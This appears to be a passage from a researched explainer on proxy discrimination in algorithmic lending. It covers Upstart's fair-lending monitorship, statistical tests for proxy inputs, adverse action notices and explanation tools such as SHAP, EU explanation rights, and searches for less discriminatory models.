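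Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the probabilities. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and 0.03% of all Black Americans and 0.01% of all white Americans live in a certain area. The product for Black people is twice the product for white people, so someone with that surname in that area has a 67% chance of being Black. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false wherever relatives live near one another.

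Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names. They ran it on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Of the people it labelled white, 86% were white, but it also labelled nearly a third of the Black voters white (140,072 of 433,825).

Such errors can hide a disparity or exaggerate it. Using self-reported race, the researchers found that Black voters would pay an average of $2.66 a month more than white voters for a standard driver's car insurance. Misclassifying people would by itself shrink the measured gap to $1.71, but using estimated race increased it to $3.42. The method tends to assign people to the largest group in their neighbourhood, so estimated race partly reflects neighbourhood, which insurers use to set prices.

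Tests for proxies have the same problem. An input based on location may look like a stand-in for race partly because the auditor used location to guess race. The test may also understate how closely an input unrelated to location tracks race.

Upstart gave its monitor, Relman Colfax, the labels it used in its own tests. A borrower with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group. The labels for sex relied on first names and an 80% cut-off. Only the labels for age came from something the borrower had stated, a date of birth.

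### The monitor's four steps

Many lenders check for proxies in simpler ways. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about US practice. Reviewers typically ask whether an input has an intuitive link to creditworthiness and whether it correlates strongly with a protected trait. Some institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs. The procedure for Upstart's model went further:

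1. Train separate models to predict the trait from all the lender's inputs, and compare them with random guessing.
2. Rank the inputs by how much each one reveals about the trait, and flag the most revealing.
3. Retrain the credit model within each group, with and without the flagged inputs.
4. Cap flagged inputs so that they no longer separate the oldest applicants from slightly younger ones.

For the first step, Relman Colfax used a form of logistic regression and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The firm scored both with F1, which combines precision (the share of people labelled as group members who really are) and recall (the share of real members that the model finds):

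F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect model has an F1 of 1. Labeling people at random, in proportion to the group's size, gives an F1 equal to the group's share of the population. The guessing score of 0.062 for age therefore suggests that about 6% of borrowers were 62 or older. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between guessing and a perfect score was closed by the better of the two models.

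| Trait | Source of the labels | F1 from guessing | Best F1 from inputs | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | Surname and address | 0.434 | 0.495 | 11% |
| Sex | First name | 0.649 | 0.748 | 28% |
| Age 62 or over | Date of birth | 0.062 | 0.557 | 53% |

The firm judged the gain substantial only for age. That makes sense, because many ordinary credit inputs measure lengths of time, such as how long someone has had an account. But the firm set no numerical threshold for a substantial gain, and the result for sex is not obviously negligible. Label quality may also explain part of the pattern, since no model can reliably predict labels that are partly wrong.

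The second step ranks inputs by information value. An analyst divides an input's values into ranges and calculates, for each range, the share of group members who fall in it (m) and the share of non-members who do (n):

information value = sum over all ranges of (m − n) × ln(m / n)

The result is zero if members and non-members have the same distribution of values. Relman Colfax flagged anything above 0.3, citing a data-science blog for this rule of thumb. By this measure, the old phone in the earlier example would score 1.66 and the overdraft flag 0.27. No input to Upstart's model reached 0.1 for race or 0.3 for sex, but several exceeded 0.3 for age.

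A ranking of single inputs can miss a trait that many inputs reveal together. Each of the 25 weak facts described earlier, for example, would score only 0.16. Relman Colfax partly addressed this by merging overlapping inputs into uncorrelated weighted sums. The firm had to remove about 200 of these sums before its predictions of race became no better than guessing, and it concluded that no single sum strongly predicted race. Many weak signals adding up would produce the same result, though the table suggests that their total was small.

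For the third step, Relman Colfax trained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on those aged 62 or over, with and without the inputs flagged for age. An input that predicts repayment only by revealing whether someone is 62 or over should be useless within either group. Removing the flagged inputs made a small but statistically significant difference in at least one of the two groups, so the firm concluded that these inputs were not acting solely as proxies for age.

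The fourth step changes the inputs. A lender might record any account older than 10 years as 10 years old, so the model cannot distinguish a borrower with a 15-year-old account from one with a 40-year-old account. Upstart already capped some inputs this way, and the flagged inputs predicted age even after capping. Relman Colfax recommended tighter caps on non-traditional inputs such as the year of an applicant's most recent degree. Capping works only when an input rises or falls fairly steadily with age. One other non-traditional input did not, so Relman Colfax relied on figures from Upstart showing that the input contributed almost equally to older and younger applicants' scores.

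### "Solely or largely"

The third step tests only part of the legal definition. An input is a close proxy if its predictive value comes "solely or largely" from the trait, but a reliable contribution within a group rules out only "solely". Suppose an input adds 4 points to predicted risk, of which 3.6 come from differences between groups and 0.4 from differences within them. With enough borrowers, the 0.4 points will be statistically significant, so the input will pass even though 90% of its contribution depends on the trait.

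Relman Colfax said it had found no evidence that the inputs' value came largely from age. To test that, an auditor would have to compare how much an input helps within age groups with how much it helps across the whole population, and Relman Colfax published no such comparison. Statistical significance can't replace one, because it depends on the number of borrowers as well as the size of the effect.

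The firm also removed all the flagged inputs at once. If one of them measured something useful about repayment, its contribution could make the others look legitimate too.

Dividing borrowers at 62 also leaves a wide range of ages in the younger group. An input such as graduation year can still separate a 25-year-old from a 55-year-old, so it could keep its predictive value within that group because it reveals age. The division matches the legal definition of elderly applicants, which starts at 62, but it is a weak test of whether an input stands in for age more generally. Retraining within five-year age bands would be a stricter test, though each band would have fewer borrowers to learn from.

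### Combinations formed inside the model

Relman Colfax's tests could not rule out proxies formed inside Upstart's model, which can arise even from inputs that individually carry no information about a protected trait. Suppose a lender records whether people order at weekends and whether they pay by card. In both group A and group B, half the people order at weekends and half pay by card. In group A, the people who order at weekends are the same ones who pay by card, while in group B they are the ones who don't. Each input has an information value of zero, but a lender could work out everyone's group by combining the two.

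The first step does offer some protection, because it uses all the inputs together. If no model could predict race from them, no combination inside the credit model could stand in for race, since every combination is calculated from the same inputs. The weak result for race is therefore evidence against hidden combinations, but only modest evidence, because a better model or better labels might have predicted race more accurately. The inputs together predicted age well, so the first step gives no such reassurance for age.

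*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to search inside a model for proxies. The method treats the model as a program made up of smaller calculations. The paper defines a program as using a proxy if one of these calculations is strongly associated with the protected trait and also influences the program's output.

They measure association on a scale from 0 to 1:

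association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z)

Here X is the component's value and Z is the trait. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, H(Z|X) is the reverse, and H(X,Z) is the total uncertainty about both. The measure works in both directions because, with enough inputs, some combination will predict almost any trait. If a definition were based only on whether the inputs reveal the trait, most models would count as containing a proxy.

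Influence is the probability that the decision changes when one randomly chosen person's value for the component is replaced with another's. Suppose the lender above refuses people who have a low income and whose two answers differ. Groups A and B are the same size, and half of each has a low income. The component "the answers differ" has an association of 1 with group membership. Replacing its value with another random person's changes it half the time, and the change affects the decision only for the half with low incomes, so its influence is 25%. An algorithm that checks every component would find it, although neither answer looks suspicious alone.

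Examining components can also expose a proxy that doesn't show in the final decisions. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that uses zip codes to infer race, but also offers loans to people who probably don't want them, so that its offers show no association with race. An adverse impact ratio based on those offers would show no disparity, but the component that sorts zip codes by race would still meet both conditions.

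In one experiment, researchers deleted gender from a dataset of about 48,000 people and trained a decision tree to predict who earned more than $50,000, treating a high income as an approved loan. The detection algorithm flagged the tree's first question, about relationship status, as a proxy for gender because the possible answers included "husband" and "wife". A repair algorithm then replaced part of the tree with a constant, which left the question in the tree but greatly reduced its influence. Anyone reading the list of inputs could have spotted this proxy. But the method also shows where in the model a proxy is, and *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper, describes how to use that location as the starting point for repair.

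The search works only with access to both the model's internal workings and borrowers' protected traits. It can miss a proxy made up of many parts that each have little influence, and checking larger collections of parts quickly becomes impractical, since even 25 inputs can form more than 33 million subsets. Datta and colleagues also proved that no definition based purely on a model's behaviour can satisfy four properties they consider natural. Their own definition therefore depends on how the model is written, so it could identify a proxy in one program but not in another that gives every applicant the same score.

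### Newer tests for single inputs

Recent work has mostly improved the tests for single inputs. One approach adds the protected trait to a regression, as Pope and Sydnor's correction does, and then measures how much each input's weight changes. This comes closer to measuring "largely" than the monitor's third step does.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, found that auditors have been calculating the margin of error for this change incorrectly. The usual formula treats the regressions with and without the trait as independent, but both use the same prices, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together. The correct variance is

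Var(b₁ − b₂) = Var(b₁) + Var(b₂) − 2 × Cov(b₁, b₂)

Suppose each estimated weight has a standard error of 3 and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.98. Ignoring the correlation gives the change in weight a standard error of 4.2, and including it gives 0.6. A change of 2 points would look like noise in the first case and a clear effect in the second.

Huang and Hooker applied both formulas to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual formula flagged none of the insurers for proxy discrimination. With the corrected formula, the change was statistically significant for all 34, and for 16 it also exceeded a separate threshold for size. The size threshold prevents a tiny effect from being treated as important just because the sample is large. The data were zip-code averages with estimated racial make-up, so the results illustrate the method and are not findings against particular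 insurers.

The method can also miss a proxy when an auditor applies it to prices instead of repayment. If a lender set prices using only the age of an applicant's phone, phone age would explain the prices completely. Adding race to the regression would not change the weight on phone age, so phone age would pass the test even if it predicted default only through group membership. To catch this, the auditor would need to run the regressions on recorded defaults.

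A different approach checks whether the auditor can state a rule that links an input to a trait. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines proxies using background knowledge, a list of known facts about how characteristics relate. The paper proves that if this list does not mention the protected trait, the method will find no proxies. A finding of no proxies could therefore just mean that nobody had written down the relevant link.

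*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) presents methods for finding inputs that reveal a trait for only a few people. Average measures such as correlation can miss these inputs. In one simulation, an input's correlation with group membership was only 0.02, but 91% of people within one range of its values belonged to the group, compared with 20% of the whole population. Sharma works for Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

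Sharma's test flags an input if the group's share in any range of values reaches a threshold:

threshold = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is how many times more common that range must be among members than among non-members. If B is 19, the threshold is 83% for a group that makes up 20% of the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would require far stronger evidence for the smaller group. The auditor must also lower the threshold when labels are estimates. In one of Sharma's examples, 95% of the people in a range belong to the group, but the share measured with estimated labels is only 86%.

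Unlike the legal definition of a close proxy, this test leaves out repayment. It can flag an input that reveals a trait but also measures something relevant to credit, so Sharma proposes adjusting such inputs instead of deleting them. A second model uses the other inputs to calculate a correction for each person, which the lender adds to the original value. In an experiment on Californian income data, having little schooling partly revealed whether someone belonged to a small racial category. One version of the adjustment reduced the group's share of people in the most revealing range from 29% to between 14% and 24%, depending on the settings. It kept 51% to 89% of the accuracy that the schooling input had added.

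However, the credit model also receives the other inputs used to calculate the correction. A flexible enough model could recalculate the correction and subtract it to recover the original value. The adjusted input would then pass the test even though the full set of inputs revealed as much about the trait as before. Sharma acknowledges that the method covers only single inputs and suggests leaving combinations to disparate-impact testing. Federal credit rules no longer recognise disparate-impact liability, although Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently interpreted the underlying statute as prohibiting disparate impact.

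## What reasons and explanations can and cannot show

A refused applicant can't run tests like these on a lender's model, but US law entitles them to an adverse action notice, a statement of why the lender refused them. Auditors and regulators also use the techniques that generate these reasons to study whole models, so it matters how much the techniques can reveal about a proxy.

### The duty to give reasons

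Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its notice rule, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, gives a lender 30 days to respond to a completed application. A lender that denies credit must either state its principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must match the factors the lender actually scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. A lender that refused people largely because of their phones would therefore have to tell them so, but would not have to explain how or why the phone counted against them. The commentary sets no maximum number of reasons but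 advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

Lenders may choose the reasons by comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Both methods are acceptable, but they can put different reasons first. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for account history and 20 for overdrafts. If people who only just passed averaged 25 and 40, the applicant's largest shortfall is on overdrafts. If all applicants averaged 30 and 35, the largest shortfall is on account history.

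### From a score to a list of reasons

A scorecard shows how many points each factor added. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one input can depend on the others, so the lender has to calculate how much each input contributed to the applicant's score, rank the contributions, and describe the largest few in words.

The Shapley value is a common way to calculate the contributions. It comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. Suppose a model predicts a 4% default risk for a typical approved customer, who has no recent overdraft, a newer phone and a long account history. It predicts 16% for a refused applicant with a recent overdraft, an old phone and a short history. The lender wants to divide the 12-point difference among the three inputs.

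It starts with the typical customer and changes the inputs to the applicant's values in every combination. Changing only the overdraft gives 10%, only the phone 6%, and only the history 5%. Changing the overdraft and phone gives 15%, the overdraft and history 11%, and the phone and history 7%. The three inputs can be changed in six orders, and the table shows how many points each input adds in each order.

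| Order of changes | Overdraft | Old phone | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdraft, phone, history | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Overdraft, history, phone | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Phone, overdraft, history | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Phone, history, overdraft | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| History, overdraft, phone | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| History, phone, overdraft | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **7.5** | **3.5** | **1** |

The averages add up to 12. The notice would list the overdraft first, then the phone, then the account history.

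The overdraft and the phone together add 3 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value assigns half of those 3 extra points to each, but this is only a rule for dividing them and doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

Ten inputs can change in more than 3.6 million orders, so lenders use software that approximates each input's contribution to the score. The best-known package is SHAP. Another method, LIME, runs slightly altered versions of the applicant's data through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results.

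The last step, translation, loses more information. Lenders usually match the top inputs to standard phrases such as "length of employment", and one phrase may cover dozens of related inputs.

### How well the tools performed

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested commercial explanation tools from seven technology companies, along with open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. They did the study for FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, in collaboration with researchers at Stanford. All the tools worked on the same credit models, which the researchers had trained on US credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017. The simple models used 44 inputs and the complex ones up to 652.

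In the study's section on adverse action notices, each tool named four inputs behind each of 3,000 refusals. Nobody knew the correct answers, so the researchers used indirect tests. In one, they found another applicant who closely matched the refused person on the four named inputs. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should usually refuse the matching applicant too.

| How the four inputs were chosen | Look-alikes approved, complex models | Inputs two tools had in common, complex models | Inputs two tools had in common, logistic regression |
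|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 1.8 of 4 | 2.4 of 4 |
| LIME | 28% | 0.3 of 4 | 1.1 of 4 |
| At random | 33% | – | – |

On the complex models, LIME did little better than choosing inputs at random. Results with SHAP also depended on how a lender used it. Some tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect, whether they helped or hurt the applicant, so an input that had strongly helped could be listed as a reason for refusal. With one such tool, the model approved 24% of the look-alikes.

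The look-alike test can't distinguish an input the model used from one that merely correlates with it, because people who match on one tend to match on the other. So the researchers also changed the named inputs in the applicant's favour and left everything else alone. Predicted default fell more when they changed the inputs that SHAP ranked as raising risk the most than when they changed those inputs' closest correlates. But the average reduction was only about 4 percentage points, enough to get 13% of the refused applicants approved. This means four accurate reasons can still leave out most of what counted against someone.

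Even the better tools, which use SHAP, agreed on fewer than half of the inputs for complex models. Blattner, Stark and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to fine distinctions, such as one tool naming a payment 30 days late and another naming one 60 days late. When they grouped the inputs into 14 broader categories, agreement among the SHAP tools rose from 1.8 to 2.25 out of 4. But agreement among the LIME tools, which had identified the reasons poorly, rose much more, from 0.3 to 1.5. Agreement on broad categories is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right.

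The companies also looked for the inputs behind disparities between minority applicants and others, using estimates of who belonged to a minority. The best tools measured both how closely an input correlated with minority status and how much the model relied on it. Their lists of ten inputs often had at least five in common. Tools that used only the correlation with minority status did badly, as did those that removed one input at a time to see what changed.

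Identifying these inputs did not make the disparities easy to fix. Giving both groups the same distribution of the named inputs reduced the disparities considerably, but dropping those inputs and retraining the model hardly reduced the disparities and often made the model much less accurate. One would expect this if the remaining inputs substituted for the dropped ones, as the email provider did in the earlier example when the lender deleted the phone.

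### When a short summary is enough for a regulator

Regulators can rarely read a complex model in full either. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask in *Unpacking the Black Box* whether a regulator should require models simple enough to read, or allow complex ones and inspect a short summary. In their analysis, the summary is a regression of the model's scores on a few inputs. The regulator can dictate the weights in that regression, and the lender decides everything else.

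Let L be the lender's preferred model and R the regulator's. Allowing a complex model is better for the regulator when

error in summarising (L − R) < error in summarising R

A summary is enough when a few inputs can describe the disagreement between lender and regulator better than they can describe the regulator's ideal model.

A summary of a model misleads when it covers the wrong inputs. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess give the example of a hiring manager whose model scores people on degrees and CV gaps. A summary that covers only degrees may be accurate, but it leaves the manager free to penalise gaps, which may be more common among women.

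They tested the idea in a simulation using about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. One summary used the five inputs that best predicted repayment, and the other used the five that best predicted minority status. The table shows the gap in approval rates between minority applicants and others, and the model's prediction error (lower is better).

| What the regulator allows | Approval gap | Mean squared error |
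|---|---|---|
| Any model | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
| Only a simple model with five inputs | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
| Complex model, summary aimed at repayment | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, summary aimed at minority status | 0.0 points | 0.1031 |

The targeted summary almost eliminated the approval gap, and the model was still more accurate than the simple one. This is good evidence against requiring simple models just so that regulators can read them. However, the approval gap could reappear if the lender set a different cut-off, because the average predicted chance of repayment still differed by 4.0 points between the groups, down from 10.1.

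The simulated regulator also had advantages that a real one may lack. It knew which disparity to look for, had estimates of who belonged to a minority, and could impose weights on the lender. It objected to every gap between the groups, including gaps caused by inputs that measure real differences in risk, so the method is better at reducing disparities than at finding proxies.

### Wrong reasons at Earnest

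A lender can also send out the wrong reasons because of simple administrative failures. When Earnest's staff refused applications by hand, they could select up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The menu did not always include the educational inputs in the company's models, which, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General, included school rank, type of degree and the college's default rate. If the real reason was missing, staff picked another.

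Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific reason. An employee then had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the application, without being able to see how the model had reached its decision. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that the resulting notices were inaccurate and broke federal and state law. Earnest denied this.

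Better explanation software would not have fixed the menu. The settlement requires Earnest to use interpretable models and to be able to check the accuracy of every reason on every notice.

### Withdrawn guidance, surviving rule

The CFPB issued two guidance documents, called circulars, on how these duties apply to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the agency said that a lender can't excuse a poor notice by arguing that its model is too complicated to understand. It also said that a lender using a separate method to explain its model must be able to show that the method is accurate. Circular 2023-03 added that reasons must not be too broad or vague, according to the text reposted by Compliance Alliance, a compliance service for banks.

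Some lenders were not meeting this standard. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes car lenders whose models sometimes used more than a thousand inputs. The lenders had not checked that their method of selecting reasons gave accurate results, and CFPB examiners told them to test it.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. But Regulation B still requires specific reasons, and the commentary still requires those reasons to match the factors actually scored. A lender whose software names the wrong inputs is therefore still breaking the rule, but it no longer has explicit federal guidance to test the software.

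### What applicants can demand in Europe

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes from data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit-scoring company can make such a decision by producing a score, even though the lender decides whether to lend. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this applies if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

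The court then considered what people can ask to know about such a decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case, notes that her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held (C-203/22) that this means a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted by the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand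 and challenge the decision.

The company does not have to hand over its algorithm. If it claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests (CDBF, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary on the case).

As written, the European rule goes further than the American one, because a European applicant can ask how the company used their data, while an American notice need only name the factors. An explanation would have helped the Finnish man whose lender at first refused to give him any reason, because it would have shown that his sex and first language were direct inputs to his score. It would help much less with a proxy that a model had learned, because it covers only one person's data.

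### The input and the trait behind it

An explanation can show which inputs a model used, but not whether an input predicted repayment by standing in for a protected trait. Suppose two lenders in different countries use the same formula, which adds 3.6 points of risk for an old phone. In one country, old-phone users default more often than other people in their own group. In the other, the phone predicts default only because one group owns more old phones and also defaults more often. If the two lenders' applicants own the same mix of phones, the Shapley values are identical, because the calculation uses the model and its inputs but not the repayment records. Both lenders could truthfully tell a refused applicant that the reason was their phone.

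Explaining the gap between groups doesn't show which inputs are proxies either. In the earlier example of the phone and the overdraft flag, a model that uses only the phone predicts an average risk 2.2 points higher for group B than for group A, and a model that uses only the flag predicts a gap of 2.3 points. A tool that ranked inputs by their contribution to the gap would rank the two about equally, although the phone is purely a proxy and the flag mostly measures real risk.

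A short list of reasons is even less likely to expose a proxy made of many inputs. In the example with 25 weak facts, each fact that counts against an applicant adds only about 0.3 points compared with the average. A typical member of group B has 15 such facts, which add 4.5 points in total. A notice limited to four reasons could cover at most 1.2 of those points, and it would probably list reasons such as an overdraft or a missed payment instead.

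An explanation can show no sign of the trait even when the model relies on it, and the same can be true of the explanations language models give of themselves. An accurate notice is still useful, because applicants can use it to decide which input to question, and investigators to decide which one to test.

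## Searching for a model that does the same job with less disparity

A lender can reduce a disparity without determining what each input is a proxy for. It can train many alternative models, measure how well each one predicts repayment and whom it would refuse, and choose one that predicts as well as the current model with a smaller gap in refusals between groups. The method works the same way whether or not US law still requires lenders to use it, which is in dispute.

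### Equally accurate models that refuse different people

Suppose groups A and B each have 500 applicants, of whom 400 would repay. One model refuses 10 reliable applicants in A and 70 in B, and approves 10 defaulters in each group. Another refuses 40 reliable applicants in each group and also approves 10 defaulters in each. Both models make 100 mistakes, and both approve 740 people, of whom 20 default. The lender has no financial reason to prefer either, but the first model's adverse impact ratio is 0.85 and the second's is 1.

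Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Imperfect models can be equally accurate but make different errors, and small choices in training affect which errors a model makes. Some of these choices are random, such as which past borrowers are in the training sample. The analyst makes others, such as which inputs to include or how large a decision tree can be. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that lenders can therefore often build many equally accurate models and pick the one with the smallest disparity.

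The table illustrates such a search with the earlier example of the old phone and the overdraft flag. It compares four simple rules for the same 1,000 applicants.

| Who is refused | Applicants approved | Default rate among them | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an old phone | 500 | 9.2% | 0.25 |
| Anyone with an overdraft flag | 660 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| Anyone with either | 366 | 6.7% | 0.17 |
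| Only people with both | 794 | 9.1% | 0.66 |

The phone rule is worse than the overdraft rule in every column, so the lender can discard it without knowing why phones predict default. Choosing between the overdraft rule and the stricter "either" rule is harder, because the stricter rule has fewer defaults but approves far fewer people and has a larger disparity. A real search compares hundreds or thousands of models, usually by plotting accuracy against disparity and discarding every model that is worse than another on both.

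The search doesn't show whether an input is a proxy, because disparity can fall when the new model drops either a proxy or a measure of real risk that counted against one group more often.

### How much room there is, and when to stop

A lender might object that when groups default at different rates, equal approval rates must cost accuracy. Laufer and colleagues calculated when this is true. They measure how useful a model is by

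utility = share of repayers approved − λ × share of defaulters approved

where λ is the weight the lender gives to approving defaulters. A perfect model scores 1. In the phone example, 8% of A and 14% of B default, so a perfect model would approve 460 people in A and 430 in B. It could equalise the groups by refusing 30 reliable members of A, which would lower its utility to 0.966 if λ is 1. Any model that scores below 0.966 therefore has an equally useful alternative with no disparity. The overdraft rule scores only 0.22.

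This refutes the claim that the trade-off is mathematically unavoidable, but it doesn't give the lender a better model, because the calculation assumes that someone can identify which applicants will repay, and lenders can't. Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding a less discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. However, a lender with full information about the population could efficiently find a model very close to the best possible one.

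Their experiments give a more realistic idea of the gains. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model on public data about who earns more than $50,000, randomly sampled up to 100 of them, and chose the one with the smallest disparity. On new data, the chosen random forest had a gap in selection rates about 1 percentage point smaller than the average candidate, and its utility was slightly higher. For logistic regression, the gap was 1.7 points smaller, but utility was lower. On a much smaller German credit dataset, the search produced no reliable improvement.

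The fresh data are essential. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid, and every new applicant. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. A court therefore can't identify a better model from measured results alone, and also has to judge whether the model would work on future applicants. A lender searching in good faith can also reject the best candidate. When the researchers retrained random forests on resampled data, the model they chose had the smallest disparity on fresh data only 37% of the time.

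Some critics worry that a search like this could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for stopping. If training another model costs $500 and the lender values each percentage point of reduced disparity at $50,000, the lender should stop once it expects the next model to reduce the disparity by less than 0.01 points. The lender can't know that expected reduction, so the researchers provide a way to calculate an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. In their tests on credit and housing data, the gains fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than 10.

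That resolves the worry only for repeating one training procedure. Different inputs or a different kind of model might still do better. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes searching across types of model as well as tuning a single type, using mortgage lending as its test case.

Another approach replaces random retraining with optimisation. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) sets limits on how many repayers a model may refuse and how many defaulters it may approve, then looks for the model with the least disparity within those limits. For models that use a weighted sum of inputs, an optimisation that runs to completion can also prove that no other model of that kind does better on the same data, which random retraining can't do. On consumer finance data, the method showed that ordinary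 models can discriminate more than their business purpose requires. However, an improvement on one fixed dataset may not carry over to new applicants.

### The search at Upstart

Lenders rarely publish their searches, so the monitorship of Upstart is unusually informative. Relman Colfax searched for an alternative model if any group's adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, or if the standardised gap in interest rates was above 0.30, provided the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Only the approval ratio for Black applicants met this test.

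The firm tried many combinations of Upstart's existing inputs, adjusted the model's settings and retrained it. It would recommend a candidate only if the candidate:

- predicted about as well as the baseline model, meaning the one in use;
- passed ordinary checks of model quality;
- created no significant new disparity for another group and did not significantly worsen an existing one;
- did not become meaningfully less accurate for another group;
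- reduced the disparity by more than chance could explain.

The first condition caused the most trouble, because someone has to decide what "about as well" means. Upstart judged its models by a confidential error score that covered both default and early repayment. The company estimated this score by cross-validation, which means dividing past borrowers into, say, five parts, training the model on four and testing it on the fifth, then repeating until each part has been used for testing.

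The five scores differ, and their spread shows how uncertain the average is:

standard error = standard deviation of the scores ÷ √(number of scores)

The standard error for Upstart's model was 10 points. If the company repeated the exercise on similar data, the average error would have about a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the original and a 95% chance of falling within 20. Relman Colfax called these ranges uncertainty intervals and accepted candidates whose average error was no more than 10 points above the baseline's. It rejected the 20-point limit because a candidate's own score is uncertain too, so a candidate near that limit could easily perform outside the range.

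Most candidates either exceeded even the 20-point limit or failed to improve approval ratios. The firm focused on two of the rest.

| Compared with the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
| Their annual rate of return | 0.45 percentage points less | 1.27 percentage points less |

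Both models would have approved more Black applicants, and Model 4 would have raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90. The public report omits the exact ratios, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap either model would have closed. Relman Colfax concluded that Model 2 would probably have been a viable alternative but did not recommend Model 4.

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so it would have gained from the extra loans, while the banks and investors that fund them would have expected less profit. But the profit estimates assume that the baseline's predictions are correct. If the baseline wrongly predicts that someone will default, a model that approves that person appears to lose money. Relman Colfax found that all three models predicted too many defaults.

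The firm also checked whether using the alternative models would mean lending to people who couldn't repay. Model 2 identified defaulters essentially as well as the baseline, so its higher error score probably came mainly from errors in predicting early repayment. Model 4 missed more defaulters but was right more often about the people it flagged.

### The test on later loans

A lender uses its model on future applicants, so a small advantage on past data may not last. To check this, Relman Colfax trained a baseline and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was 0.4 points worse. The firm divided those later loans into five parts, and the alternative beat the baseline in two of them.

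This supports the idea that a gap of several points may make little difference in use, but the test had serious limitations. The firm used data up to early 2021 to decide which inputs to remove, so information from the test period leaked into the design of the alternative. Relman Colfax said it was unclear whether this affected the result or in which direction. It may have given the alternative an advantage over the baseline, whose design did not use that information.

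The test also used a simpler model than the one Upstart ran, and covered only one later quarter. Its data, like all of Upstart's repayment data, left out applicants the company had refused. Relman Colfax interpreted the result "with some caution", and it is too weak to show that Model 2's disadvantage would have disappeared too.

### Why the parties could not agree

Upstart objected to how the monitor compared models. The monitor checked whether the alternative model's average fell within the baseline's uncertainty interval, while Upstart tested both models on the same samples and looked at the difference between them on each sample. An invented example shows how the two methods can disagree.

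| Test sample | Baseline error | Alternative error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 84 | 4 |
| 2 | 90 | 96 | 6 |
| 3 | 100 | 105 | 5 |
| 4 | 110 | 114 | 4 |
| 5 | 120 | 126 | 6 |
| **Average** | **100** | **105** | **5** |

The baseline's average has a standard error of 7.1 points, so the alternative passes the monitor's test. But the alternative is worse in every sample, and the average difference has a standard error of 0.4 points, so by Upstart's method the alternative is clearly less accurate.

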